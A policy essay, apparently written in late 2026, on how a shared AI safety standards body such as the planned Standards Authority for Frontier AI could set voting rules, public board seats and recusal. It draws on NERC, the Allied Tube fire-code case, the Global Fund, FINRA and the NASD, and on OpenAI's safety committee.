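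The cold-weather standard did worse. Many power plants had failed during winter storms in 2021 and 2022, and in June 2024 FERC approved a standard on preparing for the cold but ordered revisions by 27 March 2025. NERC (2025) announced that the revised draft had reached only 44.54%, about two points more than in the previous ballot. In January 2025 the board invoked Section 321.5, had a committee prepare a new draft and opened it to 45 days of public comment. The board then sent the standard to FERC without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

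Self-interest is one explanation for these defeats, since plant owners would have to pay for equipment and face penalties if it failed. According to NERC's white paper, voters also read each draft closely for compliance problems, and some vote no because they haven't had time to read it. We can't tell these motives apart from an overall percentage. Each round of voting still produced comments that the drafters could use. But once FERC had set a deadline, voters could delay a standard and influence its wording but couldn't stop it.

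Voters have more power to delay a standard when no regulator has ordered it. A standard on reporting sudden losses of solar and wind power began as a proposal from NERC's own technical experts. It won 32.34% approval in its first ballot in 2023 and came before the board for adoption only in June 2026, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). In a shared AI safety body with no regulator behind it, developers voting on a testing standard would have the same power to delay it.

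NERC is now changing the process. Its pool of registered voters shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024. The 2025 white paper suggested a standing body with two representatives from each of 11 sectors, and a single advisory ballot on standards that a regulator has ordered. The board would consider the ballot but could adopt the standard whatever the result, so overriding a vote would no longer be exceptional.

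Mitchell (2026) reports in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that the board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026 and that NERC took comments on the rule changes until 17 June. The new ballot body would have around 24 members. Curry writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that some utilities worry such a small group will lack the range of views that consensus requires. The American Public Power Association (2025) had earlier asked for evidence that some of the flaws listed in the white paper were real.

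AI companies already have a stake in these ballots. In July 2026 FERC ordered mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites by the end of the year (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October, though the board and regulators still had to approve them (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC had been analysing sudden disconnections of such sites since 2022, which helps explain the speed. The standards may also have passed quickly because most voters were electricity companies, while much of the burden would fall on data centres.

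### How steel companies packed a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code is an example of a safety standard set by an organisation that has a mixed membership and counts every vote the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) lists industry, labour, academia, insurers, doctors, firefighters and government among the association's members. Many state and local governments routinely adopt the code into law.

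The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding its own product, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members attending the 1980 annual meeting, according to the case summary on Justia.

Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. It recruited 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships, registration and attendance. The appeals court found in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (OpenJurist) that these actions complied with the letter of the association's rules.

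At the oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, a lawyer put the steel interests' total at 230 votes. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. If Allied's 155 recruits had not voted and all other votes had stayed the same, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 239. The association's board rejected an appeal.

The plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages before trebling, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion. The Supreme Court held that Allied could not claim the antitrust immunity companies have when they lobby a government. The judgment came eight years after the meeting, a long time to wait for a remedy if the product is a safeguard for an AI model.

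Counting votes separately by category would have made the 230 steel votes far less useful, because they would have affected only the producers' result. But Allied could have responded by registering its sales agents as distributors and the director's wife as a consumer. Categories therefore work only if someone checks who belongs in them. ANSI makes this point in its answers to comments on its rules. It argues that participants represent an interest even when they join as technical experts, and that "someone is paying for their participation".

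NERC's rules would have stopped much of the recruiting. A company and its affiliates have one vote per segment, so 100 extra employees add no votes. The ballot pool also closes early, which prevents a losing side from bringing in new voters before the next round. The white paper criticises this because it shuts out latecomers, some of whom have good reasons for joining late. An AI body could reopen the pool for each substantially new draft but keep it closed between the debate and the vote.

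### Two blocs at the Global Fund

NERC averages its segments' votes, so strong support in one segment can make up for opposition in another. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, does not allow this. Its board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for donor governments, one for private companies and one for private foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries and three for non-governmental organisations and people affected by the diseases.

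The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. With full attendance, that means seven donors and seven implementers. A proposal with those 14 votes passes, but one backed by all ten donors and only six implementers fails with 16. Any four members of one group can therefore block a decision, whereas it would take seven members to block one if the whole board voted as a single group under a two-thirds rule.

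The Global Environment Facility also requires two majorities, but one of them depends on how much each country has contributed. At the Global Fund, a donor that gives ten times as much as another still has one vote for its seat. The Global Fund's two-majority rule protects patients and recipient governments from decisions that suit only the donors.

An AI body could divide its voters into two blocs, developers and everyone else, and require both to approve a safety standard. Neither bloc could then impose a test on the other. The same rule would give developers a collective veto over halting a release, so averaging the votes across interest categories would be safer for that decision.

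### Sorting AI companies into categories

Voting on an AI standard probably requires at least six interest categories: developers, suppliers of chips and computing power, businesses that build products on the models, independent testers and researchers, public authorities, and groups that represent people exposed to accidents. Business customers need to be separate from the public because a company waiting for a new model to improve its product may want an early release as much as the developer does.

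How finely the body divides these interests into categories can decide the result. If the six categories have equal weight and a standard needs two-thirds, the three commercial categories hold half the weight and can block any standard by voting together. If the body merges them into one category out of four, they hold a quarter and can't block a standard that the other three support. Developers would therefore have reason to ask for more commercial categories, each of which might sound reasonable on its own.

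Public authorities raise a smaller problem. An agency that later reviews the body's standards shouldn't also vote on them, since it would be checking its own decision. NERC's white paper would exclude agencies that oversee NERC from the government sector's votes, for this or a similar reason.

The largest companies fit several categories at once. Google and Microsoft both train models and sell computing power, and each has invested in another developer, Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google already votes as a customer at NERC, whose February 2026 minutes list a Google employee in a seat for large electricity customers on its technical committee. That category is accurate for electricity, but it would make little sense to count Google as a customer on a standard for AI models.

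NERC's present rules let a company vote in every segment for which it qualifies. The North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), which writes business standards for gas and electricity, likewise lets an integrated company cast several votes on one motion if it has participants in several segments. The argument for this is that a company with two businesses has two interests. But NERC's task force found that such votes often conflict or duplicate one another, and some commenters complained that large utilities dominate the process. The white paper's alternative was to make each corporate family choose one sector.

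The company would still choose its own category. NAESB's rules for its electricity side let a new member name the segment it feels best fits its business. If someone challenges the member's place, 67% of that segment can vote to bar it. If Google registered as a cloud supplier in an AI body with this rule, other cloud suppliers would decide any challenge. Independent testers would have no vote, even though their own category would lose influence if developers spread across the others.

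NERC sets written criteria for joining each voting segment and proposed, in a petition to FERC, to review them periodically. An AI body could do the same with a simple test: any company that trains frontier models votes as a developer, whatever else it sells, and its corporate family gets one vote. An independent reviewer could apply the test each year and hear objections from members of any category. The rule would be crude, since Microsoft may sometimes care more about its cloud business than its models, but it would make it hard for Microsoft to choose a category for tactical reasons.

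Minority investments need a separate rule because they don't usually make two companies affiliates. Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic, but both would vote as developers, so a cap on that category would limit their combined weight. The harder case is a chip or cloud company that trains no frontier models but owns part of a developer or depends on one for much of its revenue. The body could count such a company as a developer if either its stake or the share of its revenue that comes from the developer exceeds a set limit.

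A strict revenue limit would also apply to many independent testers, since developers are their natural customers. Moving them all into the developers' category would remove much of the expertise from the other side. One solution is for developers to pay testing fees into a common fund and for someone else to choose the tester, so that no tester depends on pleasing a particular client.

It may be harder to find voters for a public category than to define the category. NERC's manual prohibits financial barriers to voting, yet the segments for electricity customers are chronically short of voters. Reading long technical drafts takes time, and few households or consumer groups can spare someone to do it. An AI body that only waived its fees would probably have the same problem, so it would also need to pay these voters for their time.

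## Public members on an industry's board: FINRA and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An organisation can also give outsiders seats on its governing board as public members. They then have a say in matters that never go to a ballot, such as whom to hire and which firm to investigate. At the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms, public members must outnumber those from the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced whether its board would include outsiders or give them a majority.

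### A plan that lost its government partner

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to test the most capable models before release. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days in advance, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities (Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).

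He expected the money to "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the body.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the proposal, but Altman's own plan is different. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A US-led forum would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models as leverage. Governments would presumably expect votes in such a forum, whereas FINRA's board has no seats for foreign states.

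The Trump administration was already considering a similar body, an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes it as an attempt to satisfy two industries. Wall Street firms feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted more predictable treatment after that summer's restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both industries would have had a larger role in setting safety standards, but it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

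Accounts differ on why the effort stalled. 李 reports that a draft executive order lost momentum after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly objected. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the objections may have made officials hesitate. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

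OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. By early December none of the companies had announced a launch, and no charter, list of directors or voting rule was public.

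Without government involvement, the Authority would lack an important part of the FINRA model. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject one even if every member of FINRA's board supports it. If the founders of the Standards Authority agreed on a weak test, nobody outside the organization could overrule them.

### What the Authority would do

The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, and would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for auditors and define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. This last task may be the most sensitive, because a developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model currently decides for itself what the promise means. It would instead have to accept a definition that its competitors helped to write.

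The working group disagrees on whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If the Authority had its own testers, its board would control their budget and could decide which models they examine first. If it relied on CAISI, the board would have less control over the evidence and could lose access to it after a change in federal policy. Stan notes that the plan does not yet define the Authority's enforcement powers, so a failed test might have no formal consequences.

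The scope is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards if their models reached a certain level. The Authority would set that level, so its board would decide which competitors must pay for testing, and a founder could gain from a threshold just low enough to include a rival. Some people in the industry also worry that open-source developers will have no part in writing standards that later apply to them.

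The group's candidates suggest that it wanted support from both US parties. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under Joe Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

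Deciding which of these people could serve as public members would take some care. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which would disqualify him from a public seat on a body that judges OpenAI's models. Friedberg's eligibility would depend on what he and his funds own. Former employees of a developer may hold its shares for years after they leave, so a waiting period alone would not make them independent. The simplest rule would require a public member to sell any stake in an AI developer before taking the seat.

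### How FINRA fills its seats

US securities law requires a brokers' association to represent its members fairly in the choice of directors. It also requires at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue securities, and who does not work for a broker. The law would therefore allow a board with a single outsider. FINRA's public majority comes from its own by-laws, which have divided the seats as follows since FINRA began in 2007 ("registered persons" are the employees licensed to deal in securities).

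| Type of governor | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | More than the number of industry governors, so at least 11 when all ten industry seats are filled | The board |
| Large firms, with 500 or more registered persons | 3 | Large firms, by election |
| Mid-size firms, with 151 to 499 | 1 | Mid-size firms, by election |
| Small firms, with up to 150 | 3 | Small firms, by election |
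| Firms on an exchange floor, independent dealers or insurance affiliates, and investment company affiliates | 1 each | The board |
| Chief executive | 1 | Sits by virtue of the office |

Roughly nine in ten FINRA member firms are small. If every firm had one vote for every seat, small firms could elect all seven of the governors chosen by firms. Separate elections by size give them three, the same number as the large firms. An AI body could use the same method to keep the biggest developers from filling all the industry seats. For example, developers with the largest training runs could elect two directors, smaller developers two, and companies that build products on the models two.

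A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. But the board appoints the public governors, so the industry governors help choose the people who are supposed to outvote them. This influence is less visible than the industry's ten seats and could matter more.

### How brokers lost control of their own regulator

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 70 of these stocks they almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, which raised dealers' profits at investors' expense. When newspapers reported the finding,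 dealers in several of the largest stocks quickly began using odd eighths, and the gaps fell by almost half.

The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996 after finding that it had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD had been much stricter with a group of small firms whose rapid trading cost the dealers money. In the settlement, the NASD agreed to fill at least half its board seats with people from outside the industry and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

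A board of competitors can thus appear strict by disciplining newcomers while ignoring a practice that all the established firms profit from. AI developers might punish a start-up for reporting an incident late but never propose a rule against a testing shortcut they all use. Competition between the members doesn't prevent this, because none of them gains from raising the subject.

The brokers gave up more control when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. The merger required new by-laws, under which a firm could vote only for the seats in its own size class. The NASD offered every member firm $35,000 if the merger went through, and the members approved it. The sum was trivial for a large bank but substantial for a firm with five brokers. Small firms were also giving up the most, though, because their numbers had let them dominate elections.

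The NASD failed to act on warnings of a major fraud even though non-industry members had held at least half of its board seats for years. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave it credible warnings that Allen Stanford's bank might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit, according to a review that FINRA's board commissioned in 2009. The governors could not act on warnings that staff set aside. The fraud eventually cost investors billions of dollars.

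### What one more seat changes

In 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to change the balance between public and industry members on its board. The effect of such a change depends on the exact numbers, because public members can outnumber industry members without holding a majority of the whole board. On a board of eleven public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive, the public governors hold exactly half of the 22 seats.

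Suppose all ten industry governors oppose a new rule, and each of the other governors, including the chief executive, independently has a 90% chance of supporting it.

| Board | Votes needed | Chance that the rule passes | Outside votes the industry needs to pass its own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 industry, 10 public, chief executive | 11 of 21 | 31% | 1 |
| 10 industry, 11 public, chief executive | 12 of 22 | 28% | 2 |
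| 10 industry, 14 public, chief executive | 13 of 25 | 82% | 3 |

With 10 or 11 public governors, one dissent from outside the industry is enough to defeat the rule. Moving from a one-seat public majority to equal numbers would therefore do little to change the industry's ability to block proposals. It would make it easier for the industry to pass them, because ten industry governors and a sympathetic chief executive could do so without any public governor's vote. With 14 public governors, the rule still passes even with two dissents from outside the industry.

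In practice, industry governors don't always vote together, and small brokers often complain about rules that large ones can easily afford to follow. The figures show the worst case for the public members, when all the industry governors vote together, and public members are on the board to deal with that case.

The argument for more industry seats is that brokers pay for FINRA, know how trading works and can tell which rules will be expensive for little benefit. Public governors with less experience might approve such rules without noticing the problem. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, so the public has some protection even if the industry gains influence on the board.

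Those who favour a public majority can answer that the SEC was also supervising the NASD while dealers kept their bid-ask spreads wide. An outside agency can examine a rule the board has passed or a penalty it has imposed, but it has more trouble noticing an investigation that never began, and that was the failure in the 1990s. The argument is stronger for the Standards Authority because, as planned, no agency would supervise it. It would therefore lack the main protection that makes industry seats at FINRA tolerable.

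### Whether public members make a difference

Research on professional regulators is not encouraging about the effect of public members. State medical boards in the United States license and discipline doctors, and most have some public members. Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen (2010) compared boards from 1993 to 2003 and found that those with more staff disciplined doctors more often, but that public oversight had no detectable effect. The public members were usually a minority, so the study is weak evidence about what a majority would do. A higher rate of discipline could also reflect worse doctors. Still, the result suggests that a body with a fixed budget might gain more from hiring investigators than from adding a few outsiders to its board.

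There is more evidence on company boards, but it is mixed. Michael Weisbach (1988) found that boards dominated by outside directors were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. But Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) found that large US companies with more independent boards did not perform better over the long term. Outsiders may be more useful for a few clear decisions that insiders find awkward than for running a business. Voting to hold back a competitor's model seems more like dismissing a chief executive than choosing a product, which is a modest argument for public members on a safety body.

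The value of outsiders also depends on how easily they can learn what they need to know. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) studied US companies that had to add outside directors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the company and got worse where they couldn't. Information about frontier AI is probably hard for outsiders to get, because the evidence is technical, much of it is secret, and most of the people who could explain it work for the developers.

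A hypothetical nine-member board that stops a release by majority vote illustrates the effect of information. Four members are lenient developers, as in the earlier example, and each votes to stop 40% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. The result depends on who holds the other five seats.

| Holders of the other five seats | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five more developers, equally lenient | 26.7% | 2.0% |
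| Outsiders who each have independent evidence, and vote to stop 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones | 66.8% | 2.0% |
| Outsiders who guess, voting to stop half the time | 39.1% | 18.9% |
| Outsiders who all follow one staff report, which is right as often as a single outsider with evidence | 70.0% | 20.0% |

Replacing five lenient developers with well-informed outsiders more than doubles the share of unsafe models that the board stops, and the board stops no more safe models than before. Outsiders who guess also stop more unsafe models than developers do, but they stop many safe ones too, which would soon give developers good reason to ignore the board.

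If all five public members follow the staff, the staff effectively make the board's decisions, because the five hold a majority. That works well if the staff are competent and free to report what they find. But if the chief executive depends on the founders for next year's budget, a public majority could accept an overly lenient report unchanged. Public members therefore need their own budget, large enough to commission a second test when a report looks doubtful, and the right to question the testers without a manager present.

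The way board members are selected can weaken their independence. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) found that boards monitored chief executives less closely when more of their directors had joined after the chief executive took office, even if those directors counted as independent. Such directors may feel they owe their seats to the person they supervise. The Standards Authority's founding companies are drawing up the shortlists for its leaders. If they also choose the first public members, and those members help to choose their successors, the founders' preferences could influence the board's membership for years.

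Congress dealt with this problem differently in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. It created a five-member board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and had the SEC appoint the members. Exactly two of them had to be current or former certified accountants. The AI developers can't copy this exactly without a government partner. They could instead ask universities, consumer organisations and insurers to nominate public members, and reserve for themselves only the right to reject a nominee for a specific conflict of interest.

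Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn of "composition drift" at FINRA, in which conflicts of interest among the public representatives gradually move the board away from public priorities. A professor with no ties to the industry might join an AI safety board and later accept research funding from a developer. Checking for conflicts only at appointment would miss this. Public members should have to report new income and investments every year and give up their seats if they no longer qualify.

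Even a well-chosen public majority could drive members away. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally can't leave FINRA and stay in business, so it has to accept losing votes. Nothing reported about the Standards Authority would stop a developer from leaving. Developers may accept outside control over incident reports and auditors' qualifications long before they accept it over releases. A multi-year funding commitment, like the three years the Frontier Model Forum requires, would at least stop a founder from withdrawing its money right after losing a vote.

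### Separating the standard from the test

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think choosing a FINRA-style body is the easy part. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps develop technical standards for US industry. The three compare developers that pay for their own evaluation with companies that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had a reason to please their customers, and many of their ratings proved far too generous.

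Their main structural proposal is to separate three functions and fund each separately from the beginning. The specification defines what counts as "safe" and "tested", and only neutral funders from outside the industry should pay for writing it. Developers would fund the shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons. Evaluation, the testing of a particular model, would be separate from both. A developer could then help build the testing infrastructure without having financial influence over the people who decide what counts as passing.

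The proposal fits the costs involved. Computing power and skilled testers are expensive, while writing a definition mostly takes time, so a foundation or a public grant could plausibly pay for it. Neutral money might be hard to find, because many donors interested in AI safety made their fortunes in technology or still own shares in developers. Separate funding would also help little if the same directors voted on all three functions, so the body would need a separate board for specifications or a rule that developers' directors don't vote on them.

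Some of the other problems they raise would affect a public majority. Tests of frontier models will produce findings that matter for national security, some of which may need to be secret, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. If only members with a security clearance could see the secret findings, a board with eight public members and seven from industry might have only three public members able to take part in the most important votes. An AI body could avoid this by having enough public members cleared before it starts work, and by requiring a public majority among those who vote as well as on the full board.

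The board's dependence on developers for access to their models is another weakness. Outside testers currently see a model only when the developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. A developer that expects to lose a vote could delay access so that the board has too little evidence to decide. Membership would have to require developers to grant access to each model by a set deadline.

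Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that the science of testing frontier models is settled. Benchmarks become too easy, test results often lack a measure of uncertainty, and a certificate loses its value when the system changes after the test. A board should therefore treat approval as temporary and vote again after a major change. Repeat votes would protect the public better than a single vote on release day, but would give competitors more chances to interfere with a model already on sale.

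The paper predicts that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Giving one or two public seats to experts from allied countries might reduce these governments' objections, though a government that wants authority over models in its own market would hardly be satisfied with one vote on a private board. The paper also says the public will not trust a body that tests for weapons and hacking but ignores people's concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. Public members could put those subjects on the agenda if the charter lets the board consider them.

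### Objections to a private regulator

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research organisation, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a self-regulatory organisation can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He treats the question of who decides when and how companies deploy AI models as a matter for democratic oversight. He also worries that a hurried response to the summer's incidents could lock in rules that benefit a few established companies and their investors.

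This objection applies even if every board member is independent and competent. Public members of a private body have no mandate from voters, and voters can't remove them. Yet their decisions about acceptable risk would affect people who never agreed to them. But the federal system Steele wants doesn't exist, and Congress may take years to create it. In the meantime, a narrow private body could do useful work on incident reports and auditors. Its existence could also make legislators feel less urgency, which is a reason for its charter to state that it would hand over functions to a public regulator if one is established.

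Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that he did not object to guardrails, and that the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his complaint matches the record of the NASD, which treated small firms more harshly than the dealers who dominated it. A public majority would help if its members heard directly from companies outside the body before voting on a standard.

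David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar argument against Amodei's November proposals for mandatory audits and risk assessments. He wrote that large developers can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, but businesses that customise many small models can't. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports his comments and safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. Exempting models below a capability threshold would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would make the vote on the threshold even more valuable to the companies near it.

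Amodei does not think a voluntary arrangement is enough. Although his company is one of the three behind the Standards Authority, he wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The two positions are compatible if the Authority is a temporary measure. A legal mandate also brings difficulties, as with FINRA, which litigants are challenging in court over how much government power a private body may exercise. But without a mandate, a developer that doesn't want public members judging its models can decline to join.

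## Who casts a firm's vote, and whom that person answers to

The person who casts a company's vote usually works for the company and can lose the job. How a developer votes on a rival's model therefore depends on who appoints its representative, who gives the instructions, and who inside the firm can overrule those instructions. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent non-profit can halt a release regardless of what the chief executive has promised. At Meta, the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes.

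### One vote, from the firm to the meeting

In the invented case of the seven developers, one of the five ordinary members must cast its single vote on whether to hold back a rival's model for thirty days. Its representative receives the testers' report on Monday and sends it to the firm's safety team, which takes two days to judge the evidence. On Thursday the chief executive, who wants the same customers as the rival, decides to support the halt. The representative votes on Friday. The other members see only that vote, so they can't tell whether it was based on the safety team's judgment or the firm's sales forecast.

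A firm that appoints its representative can normally replace that person too, so it hardly needs to give written voting instructions. A fixed term on the shared body's board would let the representative keep the seat after a vote the firm disliked, but the firm could still deny that person a promotion or fire them.

The representative's job also affects the vote. A policy executive knows what regulators and rivals will accept but relies on colleagues to interpret test results. A safety lead can question the testers directly but may have no authority to delay a product. A member of the firm's own board has more authority but works part-time and may hear about the problem last. For a vote on a model, a safety lead with written authority from the chief executive seems the best choice, because the meeting will mostly be about evidence.

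That authority should leave room for judgement. If all seven representatives arrive with fixed instructions, the discussion can't change any votes, and the members lose the main protection against strategic voting. A firm could instead decide in advance which findings justify a halt and let its representative judge whether the evidence meets that standard. This would also save time in an emergency.

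### Loyalty to two organisations

In company law, members of an organisation may generally vote in their own interest, but directors owe loyalty to the organisation on whose board they sit, even if their employer chose them. At the Frontier Model Forum, firms act only through the directors they appoint, so a director from Google should formally put the forum's interests ahead of Google's when voting. In practice the duty is weak, because a trade association exists partly to serve its members, and the director can usually argue that what suits Google also suits the forum.

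The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. They didn't show the study to UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21. The court held that a person who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both companies.

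The problem in that case was information, and abstaining from a vote would not have solved it. A director of a shared safety body might learn from its meetings that a rival's release will be delayed by a month, which would help the director's employer plan its own launch. Or the director might know from work that the employer's model has the flaw under discussion, and keep quiet. The body therefore needs rules on what directors may report to their employers and what they must disclose to the board.

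A body could avoid the divided duty by treating representatives as delegates who openly vote on behalf of their firms. That would be more honest, but then nobody would owe loyalty to the body itself unless it also had public members.

### When recusal empties the board

Recusal is simplest when a board votes on a member's own model. The developer should present its evidence and answer questions, then leave before the debate and the vote. Competition alone can't be grounds for recusal, because all the members compete and nobody would be left to vote. A rival should probably vote but disclose any competing release it has planned for the next few months.

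Investors and suppliers are harder to deal with. An investor gains if the developer's model sells well but may also sell a competing model, so it could be biased either way. A cloud company that supplies the developer might expect a halt to cut its sales. Long contracts reduce that risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, regardless of how much computing power it uses. A thirty-day halt wouldn't reduce those payments, though a halt that ruined Anthropic would.

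Suppose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, form a board. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. In November 2025 Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI buys computing power from Amazon under a $38 billion contract signed that same month. The table shows which firms could vote if each had to abstain from decisions on its own models and on those of any firm it is tied to by one of these investments or the computing contract.

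| Developer of the model | Other members that must stay out | Members left to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI | Amazon, Google |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Microsoft |
| Google | Anthropic | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI |

With a quorum of three, this board could vote only on Google's models. OpenAI has also used Google's cloud, and if that counts as a tie, the board couldn't vote on any firm's models. Adding Meta, the forum's sixth member, might not help much, since Anthropic has also done business with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

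Recusal is meant to prevent favouritism, but it can also decide the result. If stopping a model always takes three votes, the board can't stop Anthropic's model, because only OpenAI may vote. If it takes a majority of those allowed to vote, OpenAI alone decides whether its closest competitor may launch.

Courts handle this problem with the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case that would disqualify all of them, such as a dispute over judges' pay. A safety body could do the same, but limiting recusal to large financial ties would work better. Microsoft's $5 billion investment would have bought about 1.4% of Anthropic at the roughly $350 billion valuation that followed the deal. With a 5% limit, that investment alone wouldn't exclude Microsoft from votes on Anthropic's models, but its much larger stake in OpenAI would still exclude it from votes on OpenAI's. Independent substitutes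 could vote in place of members who still had to recuse themselves.

### OpenAI's safety committee

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, and the outside investors include Microsoft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms in an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who in return did not object to its restructuring.

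The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the agreement, the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. But he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

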